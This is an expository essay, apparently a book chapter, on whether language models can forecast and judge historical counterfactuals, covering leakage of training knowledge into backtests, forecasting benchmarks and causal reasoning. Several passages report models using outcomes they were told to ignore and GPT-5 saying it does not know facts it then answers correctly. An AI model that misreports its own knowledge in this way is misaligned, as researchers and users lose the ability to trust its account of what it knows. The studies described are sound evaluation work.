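If simulated ignorance worked, researchers could run backtests on any period in history. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested it with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read about them. The other 276 had outcomes from after all the cutoffs. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and compared the two sets:

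gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero. The instruction closed only 48% of the original gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on questions about politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that the instruction works less well for elections and wars because so much has been written about them.

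Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. The three models trained specifically to reason had larger remaining gaps than the other six (0.086 against 0.064), although their written reasoning was slightly more often free of references to later events (98.8% of the time against 98.2%). Both groups had gaps despite these high rates, which shows that a lack of such references is no evidence that a forecast is free of leaked knowledge.

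Sometimes the leak was visible in the model's explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application. They did so in March 2023, nearly three months after the model's knowledge was supposed to end.

Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it does not seem to be the better forecaster in general.

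Researchers also cannot rely on asking a model what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 American economic facts, such as share prices and inflation rates. For each fact, the models chose a value from a short list and indicated whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the harder facts, compared with about 27% expected by chance, but it claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It also chose the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know.

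GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct. When Qian and colleagues told it that the date was 31 December 2020 and asked for a prediction, it again said it did not know and predicted $55.51. Across all the facts, giving GPT-5 a past date reduced the share it said it knew from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

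The correct value was always among the options, so GPT-5 may have identified some prices that it could not have produced without them. Guessing alone does not explain its accuracy, because on facts it reported as unknown, it was right 75% of the time before its knowledge cutoff and 33% afterwards. Fischhoff's students also failed to answer as if they had not read the outcome, but they knew which outcome they had read, whereas a model can give the correct answer to a question after reporting that the answer is unknown to it.

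### Recency and the limits of a score

Models can score better on older questions without leakage, because their knowledge is more current for questions close to their training cutoff. Their training data covers the period just before the cutoff more heavily than earlier years, and their knowledge goes out of date after it. Similarly, someone who has followed German politics until last month will forecast a vote next month better than a vote two years away, without having seen either result.

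Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the effect of recency can closely resemble leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have learned the outcomes in training. They then compared performance on the earlier and later halves of the questions, as if checking for leakage. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for how well human forecasters had done, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged all four.

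They also proved that scores alone can never settle the matter. For a question from before the cutoff,

observed error = honest error − leakage

where the honest error is what the model would have scored using only legitimate information. A backtest gives the observed error and nothing else. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.10 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Its honest error on the earlier questions might have been 0.20, in which case leakage improved the score by 0.10. It might also have been 0.10, with no leakage at all, because the model knew that period better. Since a Brier score can be as high as 1, any amount of leakage from 0 to 0.90 fits the data, and adding more questions does not narrow the range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is clean.

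### How a little leakage goes a long way

Zhang and Stadie then worked out how much leakage should help on a single question. They assume that it pulls a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If *h* is the honest forecast, *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete memory of the answer, then

forecast = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *o*

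The distance between the forecast and the outcome shrinks by a factor of (1 − *w*), so the squared error shrinks by (1 − *w*)². The improvement in the Brier score is therefore

inflation = honest error × (1 − (1 − *w*)²) = honest error × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a forecaster with no knowledge of the outcome would have given a probability of 0.3 to an event that happened. The Brier score for that forecast is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the model gives its memory of the outcome a weight *w* of 0.5, its forecast becomes 0.65 and the score falls to 0.1225. This improvement of 0.3675 is 75% of what complete memory of the outcome would have given. Even a *w* of 0.3 gives 51%. A vague association between a name and a victory could therefore be enough to make a model's score badly misleading, even if the model does not remember the outcome clearly.

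The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it heavily. If a forecast made without leakage gave a probability of 0.9 to an event that happened, its squared error was only 0.01, so leakage could barely improve it.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of a Qwen model further on text that included made-up news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's reports stated the outcomes. The two copies did equally well on questions with no reports. One report improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The formula predicted the effect well for most levels of difficulty but overestimated it for the hardest questions, where the model made less use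 of what it had read.

### Two ways to separate them

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as the date of the model's training cutoff. Researchers can use that date in a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at a boundary. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training text, but a model's memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the model's error jumps there, the size of the jump estimates the leakage just before that date, though not for events years earlier.

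The other source is a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes, which allows the same difference-in-differences calculation that economists used for the minimum wage. Here it is with invented Brier scores:

| | Before the first model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Clean model | 0.17 | 0.22 | +0.05 |

leakage = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03

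The clean model's error also rises, and leakage can't explain this, so 0.05 of the first model's rise is attributed to recency. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated leakage, which makes the first model's corrected score on the earlier questions 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. This correction is valid only if recency affects both models equally. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model, the estimated leakage for their main test case rose to 0.055, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to benefit much from recency.

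With a better-matched model, they found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison. Those five may still have some leakage, since the tests could reliably detect only leakage above about 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model. In a more sensitive comparison, which used forecasts that related models had made before the events, they did find a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. That jump does not directly measure how much GPT-5.5 gained per question. In the experiment with planted leakage, the same kind of estimate was about twice the true figure.

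### How much of the gap is recency?

The remaining gap in Li and colleagues' experiment averages about 0.07 across their nine models. Zhang and Stadie found gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in models where leakage was impossible. If recency had as strong an effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, it would account for roughly 60% to 85% of what they attribute to leakage. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different models, questions and periods, and only Zhang and Stadie adjusted for the human forecasters' scores.

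Li and colleagues considered whether the later questions were simply harder. Metaculus users scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 on the earlier one and 0.243 on the later one. But those users made their forecasts within two weeks of each question opening, with access to that week's news, while the models were told to use nothing from after January 2023. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most 16 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones, so it would probably do worse on the later ones anyway.

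Other parts of their evidence are harder to explain by recency. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped by about 0.17 at its later one. Recency should change error gradually rather than suddenly, so this is an informal version of the regression discontinuity. However, the scores are quarterly averages for two models, which are too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep slope with much confidence. When the two models were compared on the same questions, DeepSeek's advantage of 0.068 was close to what recency alone produced elsewhere, but their cutoffs were only about four months apart, so recency should have had less effect here.

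Both papers could be right, because a leak of 0.03, for instance, would be a large part of Li and colleagues' remaining gap but too small for most of Zhang and Stadie's tests to detect. The answer about NATO shows that models sometimes use outcomes they have been told to ignore. Simulated ignorance is therefore unreliable, but nobody yet knows how much it inflates scores on average. The 52% of the gap that remained is better read as a maximum for the leak.

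### What the remedies achieve

Better prompts are the easiest remedy to apply. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that instructions to forget had potential but clear limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reported better results with prompts that have a model recall relevant knowledge before answering. The gains were largest on questions where the knowledge to be ignored was a cause of the answer rather than the answer itself, which is the hardest kind to set aside and the most common in history. But prompting still depends on the model following the instructions, and Qian and colleagues' results show that this guarantees little.

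Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's reasoning from outside with a system called TimeSPEC. It has a model search for evidence and draft a forecast, then splits the draft into claims and looks up when each became public. It discards claims that are too recent, searches again for older evidence, and has the model make a final forecast using only the remaining claims.

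Leakage can be measured as the share of a model's reasoning that rests on later information, with each claim weighted by how much it affects the forecast. If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first rests on later information, the leakage is 60%. On 1,942 questions from before the cutoffs of three models, date-filtered search without checking gave leakage of 4.7% to 13.1%. TimeSPEC cut this by 83% to 89%, and the Brier score worsened by no more than 0.015.

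*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model itself to avoid evidence from after a chosen date. For each practice question, the model writes several answers and lists its evidence with dates. If any answer in the group uses evidence from after the chosen date, the training rewards answers only for avoiding such evidence. An answer with *n* leaked claims gets a reward of e^(−0.5*n*), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. Accuracy affects the reward only when no answer in the group contains a leaked claim.

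They compared TEMPO with TimeSPEC on three tasks: ranking five companies' shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, predicting basketball players' salaries, and predicting court rulings. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B. Leakage here is the plain percentage of claims that are too recent, and higher scores are better. A random ranking of shares would score 0.5 on average.

| | Shares: leakage | Shares: score | Salaries: leakage | Salaries: score | Rulings: leakage | Rulings: score |
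|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 12.7 | 0.690 | 11.9 | 0.558 | 2.1 | 0.675 |
| Date-filtered search | 6.8 | 0.603 | 3.7 | 0.778 | 4.0 | 0.890 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.5 | 0.590 | 0.7 | 0.656 | 0.8 | 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 2.4 | 0.630 | 1.7 | 0.631 | 0.6 | 0.741 |
| Instruction only, outcomes after cutoff | 0.2 | 0.497 | 0.4 | 0.549 | 0.0 | 0.647 |

TimeSPEC had lower leakage on two of the three tasks here, and on all three with an older Qwen model. TEMPO takes fewer resources to run once trained, because it needs no searches, but it requires access to the model's weights.

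Both methods check only the evidence that a model writes down, and the share rankings suggest that this is not enough. In December 2019 nobody could have known that a pandemic was about to ground airlines and fill hospitals, yet TEMPO scored 0.630 on that period. The model without TEMPO's training scored 0.497 on a period its data did not cover. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference to real forecasting from older evidence, but TEMPO could also have recalled the pandemic and cited older sources in support. Its training may even encourage this, since it rewards correct answers about events already covered in the model's data, provided that the evidence looks old enough.

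Two further methods detect leakage without removing it. One is the recall probe from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the source of the question about Amazon's capital spending. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the measure of recall is

recall = P(up) + P(down)

Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama 3.3 70B put the probability that the shares rose at about 0.9999. When the model was asked to forecast share prices from news headlines, its forecasts were better where its recall was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32% for share prices and 12% for companies' capital spending. The effect disappeared for dates after the model's cutoff.

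This is good evidence that memory was improving the forecasts. A high recall score for a single event proves less, because the probe measures how readily the model answers, not how accurately. Qian and colleagues found that the same Llama model stated that it knew economic facts dated as late as early 2023, although its accuracy had fallen to chance for facts dated nearly two years earlier.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models figures for American growth, inflation and interest rates, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They used two versions of the prompt that differed only in the date, which was either the real one, such as May 2005, or February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 apart from the figures supplied. A model that followed this instruction should make the same forecasts in both.

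All three models failed. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the figures for November 2008 carried their real date, the models' answers mostly described the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, the answers put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for the real date often mentioned no later events and seemed quite logical, and only the comparison between the two dates raised doubts about them.

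Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a model might treat 2030 differently for reasons unrelated to leakage, and that a model that passes the test might be using later knowledge in both versions. The result also resembles Jia's experiment with false dates, where the label "September 2008" influenced the model more than the data did. Jia also found that the size of the measured effect can change when the same model runs at a different numerical precision, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for another.

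### A model asked whether 1914 was avoidable

Every current commercial model has read about the First World War, so no questions about the war fall after a training cutoff and could serve as a comparison. The conditions are also about as favorable to heavy leakage as they could be, because the outbreak of a general war surprised many people at the time and historians have written about it ever since. Suppose a well-informed person in early June 1914 would have put the chance of a general war that summer at 5%. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.9025. With *w* at 0.5, a model would forecast 52.5% and score 0.226. The model would look far more perceptive than the well-informed person, and its explanation might cite only the alliances and war plans that people knew about then.

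Leakage is a worse problem when the question is whether the war was avoidable. In a backtest, it pulls a forecast towards the truth and raises the score. In a historical counterfactual, it would pull the answer towards what actually happened, which may be wrong once the premise has changed. If the best estimate of the chance of war without the assassination is 30%, the same pull would raise it to 65%. The model would make the war seem more inevitable than it was, and there would be no outcome to check its estimate against. Nobody has measured *w* for questions of this kind, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the bias.

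Complete ignorance would also be the wrong standard, because the first of Pearl's steps relies on evidence from the real July crisis. Historians have also learned a great deal from archives that opened after the war. The model should use this evidence to work out how the governments would have behaved, without assuming that the war was inevitable because it happened. None of the remedies can make that distinction, because they sort information only by its date.

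Telling a model to answer as if it were June 1914 does little good. The model would probably adjust its wording, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions work worst for famous political events. A version of the fake-date test is more useful. A user can describe the crisis with invented countries and no dates, ask for the chance of war, and compare the answer with the one given for the real names. A large difference would show that the answer depends on recognising 1914, but a small one would prove little, because a murdered heir, an ultimatum and two alliances are easy to recognise under any names. To estimate the leakage itself, researchers would need to compare the model with a vintage model whose training data contained nothing about the war.

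## Forecasts of events the model cannot know

Leakage is impossible when a model makes its forecast before the event. In such tests, the best AI systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters, at least over weeks or months. Forecasting is relevant to historical counterfactuals because both involve judging how people and governments act. But someone can predict an event well without knowing what causes it, so forecasting skill is only partial evidence that a model can answer what-if questions.

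### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a leading test with 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices or records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The Institute compares AI systems with the general public and with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

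In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that models had overtaken the public but not superforecasters. The median public forecast had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year. Superforecasters were still well ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against its 0.101.

By July 2026 that lead had almost gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, was also the first to rank above them on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the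 one between their overall scores would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the other two companies' systems the figure was about 15%, which makes a real gap more plausible.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The Institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, and that this group mostly did neither. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

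In mid-November 2026, an entry called model-4 led the main leaderboard with 69.5, according to FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems and whose own best entry ranked 19th of 506. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The 69.5 is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 69.3 in early July, reported in Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, because the scale shifts as new questions enter the pool. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts had not changed.

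### The market price as a crutch

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the source of that drop, also measures how much forecasters add to what ForecastBench gives them. On market questions, all entrants, including the superforecasters, can see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. That price is a good forecast. On the figures for 11 August, someone who copied it would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying.

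Dominus also ran a harder test, comparing each entry with the price on the day the forecast was due, which no entrant had been shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have done so if tested alone.

The Institute runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On market questions, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree, but most of these models' performance clearly came from the price.

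No prediction market has estimated how likely war would have been in 1914 without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand. The nearest equivalent is the balance of opinion among historians, and a model that is good at adjusting other people's estimates might do little more than repeat that opinion.

### Professional forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus, the forecasting site, runs tournaments that pit AI systems, or bots, against its professional forecasters, and it hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It combines the forecasts of the best bots into a team and does the same for the professionals. In the scores below, zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative number means that the bots did worse:

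| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer result far too close to show that either side was better. For the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. That interval is consistent with a modest lead by the professionals, but not with one like the 20-point lead they had in 2025.

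Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to a team lowers its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the Metaculus Cup for summer 2026, where bots and members of the public answered the same questions, a bot called laertes had the top score. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he had changed his mind by August (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the tournament results are consistent with his new view.

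Questions on forecasting sites tend to cover topics that interest competitive forecasters. A typical Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that skill on benchmarks of such questions carries over to forecasting in general, and it may carry over even less well to counterfactual questions about 1914.

### Research and judgement in Bench to the Future 2

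Nobody can repeat a live test under the same conditions, because the news keeps changing. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, addressed this with a test called Bench to the Future 2. It has 1,417 questions on subjects such as regulation, court cases, diplomacy and markets. FutureSearch, where the researchers work, asked the questions in October 2025, and they had answers by the end of the year. For each question, a program saved about 10,000 web pages, creating a fixed collection of some 15 million documents. Agents, meaning models that can run their own searches and read pages, can search this collection repeatedly without finding anything newer. The models tested all had training cutoffs before October 2025.

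Liptay and colleagues ran each model twice. First it did its own research. Then it received summaries of research that someone else had done, with no chance to search further, so that any difference between models had to come from judgement. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
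| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the best forecasts when it could search, but Gemini's were better when both models had the same evidence. Opus seems to have led mainly because it found more useful pages. The ranking also depends on the prompt. With the same supplied evidence and a longer prompt containing forecasting advice, Gemini scored 0.129, slightly better than Opus with its own research.

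The average of four agents' forecasts was more accurate than any single agent's. A more elaborate combined system did better still, scoring 0.119 against 0.130 for Opus on the same questions (lower is better). Discussion of how the forecast might be wrong was among the three most prominent features in 38% of the combined system's explanations, compared with 10% of Opus's. Presentation may explain part of this difference, since Liptay and colleagues had designed a structure for the combined system's explanations.

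FutureSearch has since tested newer models on 2,386 questions from April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and GPT-6 Astra 0.135, though Astra ran at a low reasoning setting and Opus at a very high one. FutureSearch found no leakage in Opus 5's forecasts but could not rule out an advantage from recency. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because the questions are different.

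### Threats, incentives and broken patterns

The study's analysis of mistakes is its most useful part for historical reasoning. Expert human forecasters read Opus 4.6's explanations for 130 questions on which it had done badly, either in absolute terms or relative to the combined system. Including the second group helps protect against hindsight bias, because the combined system had done better on those questions without knowing the outcome. The experts found significant reasoning errors on only 24 of the 130 questions. On most of the others, Opus had reasoned well but still given a poor forecast.

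One question was whether Nigeria's union of university staff would call a national strike lasting at least a week between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one. Its president promised "no going back". Opus put the chance of a new strike at 72%, and at 75% on a second run. But the president had also said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do. Opus noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. The combined system gave 30%, citing progress in the negotiations and the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks' grace. The union suspended the warning strike, and the two sides signed an agreement in December.

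Opus had treated the union's bargaining threat as a commitment. Historians have to make the same kind of judgement about the ultimatums and promises of July 1914, but the union's real intentions became clear within weeks.

Other errors came from misreading what leaders stood to gain. Liptay and colleagues include a forecast about a Brazilian recycling bill among these errors. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on the bill in 2025 without holding one. Opus gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year and the combined system gave it 70%, and it passed.

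Opus also sometimes projected a past pattern forward after something had disrupted the process behind it. This mistake is especially relevant to historical counterfactuals, because their premise is a disruption. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a question about next month, but in a counterfactual it could encourage premise drift, with the model treating actual history as the status quo.

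### When searching makes forecasts worse

More evidence does not always improve forecasts. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 216 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each question, a model could read only posts and comments written before a chosen date, usually a few weeks before the market closed. All nine models predated the events.

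Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. The score of the best, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. The exception was a small reasoning model, whose long chains of reasoning may have crowded out the evidence.

Whether searching helped depended on the subject. It corrected more answers than it spoiled for sport, awards and commodity prices, where Reddit users discuss checkable facts. It reduced accuracy most in entertainment, where nearly all the questions were about whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and a model usually answered "no" when it could not search. Searching turned up fans predicting a hit, and the model treated their enthusiasm as evidence.

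Ye and colleagues chose questions that favour searching. They kept only those for which the archive contained strong evidence from before the event, and they judged this partly by whether the evidence supported the actual outcome. Models would probably gain less from searching on an ordinary set of questions. All nine models were also fairly small, and the strongest current ones may be better at telling excitement from evidence.

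### Badly framed questions about the war in Ukraine

A forecaster also needs a question with a clear answer. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, Adler (2025) reports that Good Judgment asked four chatbots to write forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about United Nations action, which Russia can veto in the Security Council. Gemini's questions assumed that casualties were known exactly and positions to the kilometre. Claude asked about a 50% change in sanctions without explaining how to measure sanctions. Grok wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting had ended.

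Adler, who writes such questions for a living, gives examples rather than counts, and the models were from late 2025. Still, the 1914 question can be unclear in similar ways, so a user who lets a model frame a what-if question should check that two people could agree on what counts as a "yes".

### Picking winners among new ventures

The clearest case of models forecasting better than people comes from a test in business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. The projects had launched after all the models' training cutoffs, and nobody yet knew how much each would raise. The models compared each pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. Csaszar and colleagues used these to rank the projects and later compared the ranking with the money raised.

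Gemini 2.5 Pro put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human. Gemini's rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, while those of the 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Neither pooling the forecasts nor combining people with models beat Gemini on its own.

Thirty projects from one site are a small sample, however many comparisons one makes among them, and most of the managers were not experts in crowdfunding. Still, the advantage is large, and it shows that a model can predict from a description of a venture how thousands of strangers will respond.

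If projects with professional videos raise more money, a model can use this to rank projects, even if the videos themselves make no difference and well-organised founders simply tend to make them. The tournament did not test whether a model can predict if paying for a video would bring a founder more money.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Historical counterfactuals have the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 pairs of rival states, half of them on calm terms and half on tense ones. Calm pairs usually sign treaties and tense pairs usually do not. The treaties have no effect at all. War follows for 2% of the calm pairs and 20% of the tense ones, whether or not they signed:

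| | Pairs | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, treaty | 400 | 8 |
| Calm, no treaty | 100 | 2 |
| Tense, treaty | 100 | 20 |
| Tense, no treaty | 400 | 80 |

Of the 500 pairs that signed, 28 went to war. Of the 500 that did not, 82 did. So

P(war | treaty) = 28/500 = 5.6%

P(war | no treaty) = 82/500 = 16.4%

War is about a third as common after a treaty, although the treaties prevented nothing. To find the effect of bringing treaties about, imagine that somebody makes every pair sign. Half are still calm and half still tense, so in the notation Pearl used for the barometer,

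P(war | do(treaty)) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

Stopping every pair from signing gives 11% too.

Scoring forecasts would not expose a mistaken belief that treaties prevent war. A forecaster who knew nothing about the pairs of states and always answered 11% would have an average Brier score of 0.098. A forecaster who knew which pairs had signed, and answered 5.6% for those and 16.4% for the rest, would improve the score to 0.095 and be perfectly calibrated. A treaty is evidence of how well two states get on, so a forecaster can use it while being wrong about what treaties do.

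The mistake produces wrong answers to what-if questions. For a tense pair of countries that signed no treaty, the probability of war would still have been 20% if they had signed one. A model that reported the conditional probability would answer 5.6%, wrongly implying that a treaty would have made war less likely.

Conditional questions in forecasting tournaments do not solve this, because forecasts are still scored only against what happens. When a site asks "If the two states sign a treaty this year, will they be at war by 2030?", it normally cancels the question if they don't sign. The forecast is scored only if the states choose to sign, so the best answer is the conditional probability of war given that they signed.

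The archduke's survival raises the same problem. A conditional forecast would average over all the ways he might have lived, including the Serbian government arresting the plotters. The historian is asking only what would have happened if the archduke's car had kept to its route.

### The causal knowledge in a good forecast

The forecaster who relies on treaties does well only while states keep signing them for the same reasons. Suppose a great power starts pressing every tense pair of states to sign, while calm pairs carry on as before. Then 900 pairs have treaties, 400 calm and 500 tense, and 108 of them (12%) go to war. The forecaster who still answers 5.6% is badly wrong. One who knows that tension causes the wars, and sees why the new treaties were signed, can give the right figure. To score well over enough changes like this, a forecaster needs some knowledge of causes.

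Real forecasting questions often involve such changes. To predict the Nigerian strike, a forecaster had to judge what the union would do if the government made an offer, which is a what-if question. The experts who reviewed Opus's mistakes mostly found gaps in this kind of understanding. A model that forecasts politics as well as professionals do, without copying their forecasts, probably captures fairly well how leaders respond to incentives.

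It is unclear how much of a forecasting score depends on anything beyond expecting old patterns to continue. Most forecasting questions cover a few months, during which those patterns usually hold. In the pool from which Ye and colleagues drew their questions, 83% of the markets with a yes-or-no result resolved "no", so a model that expects little to happen would often be right. Forecasting results are therefore better evidence about what-if questions that stay close to familiar patterns, such as whether a government would have survived a particular vote, than about questions that depart far from them, such as how Europe would have developed without the First World War.

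### Tests that would separate the two

A randomised experiment removes the ambiguity. If a lottery decided which states signed treaties, calm and tense pairs would be equally likely to sign, so the conditional probability would equal the effect of intervening. Nobody can assign treaties by lottery, but governments do assign places in schools and training schemes that way. Vivalt's test of economic forecasts uses experiments of this kind, so it is better evidence of causal knowledge than ForecastBench.

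Researchers could also ask a model to forecast two results for the same training scheme: the difference in later earnings between people who chose to join and people who did not, and the difference when a lottery decided who joined. People who volunteer for training may already be more determined to find work, so the first difference will often be larger. If both results came out after the model's cutoff, researchers could score both forecasts. A model that had learned only correlations would do well on the first and badly on the second.

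Close votes allow a similar test in politics. Before a set of local referendums, a model could forecast what would happen in each town if the measure passed and if it failed. Researchers could later compare towns where it narrowly passed with towns where it narrowly failed, since luck largely decides such close results. The average difference between the two groups would show whether the model's forecast effects were about right, although no single town would show what would have happened if its vote had gone the other way.

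In a simulated world, researchers can repeatedly run events with and without a change from the same starting point. They could show a model the treaties and wars in a game with hidden tensions, then ask what would happen if a player were forced to sign a treaty. Because the designer sets the game's rules, success would show that the model can distinguish causes of war from signs of it, but not that it can identify the causes of real wars.

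A user can check a model's forecasts of war for consistency without knowing whether war breaks out. The user can ask how likely war is given only that two rivals sign a treaty, and then how likely it is if a third power makes them sign regardless of how they get on. The first probability should normally be lower, because a freely signed treaty is a sign of good relations. A model that gives the same figure for both, and cannot explain why the reason for signing would make no difference, is probably treating what the treaty shows about relations as something the treaty causes.

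## Models trained only on old text, and simulations of past decisions

When a model forecasts future events, the outcome cannot be in its training data, but such forecasts cannot show how the model would have judged the situation in July 1914 without information about what followed. For that, researchers need a vintage model, which is trained only on old text. Its training data will not include the outcome, provided that its builders excluded all later text.

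### Building a model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that was the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

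A program removed documents from the collection if their wording did not belong to the period. The trained model could continue a passage of text but could not hold a conversation. Companies usually teach this with modern example chats, which would have brought in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues instead made examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. However, they used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers, and they accept that this left some modern habits; an earlier version wrote in listicles after this stage.

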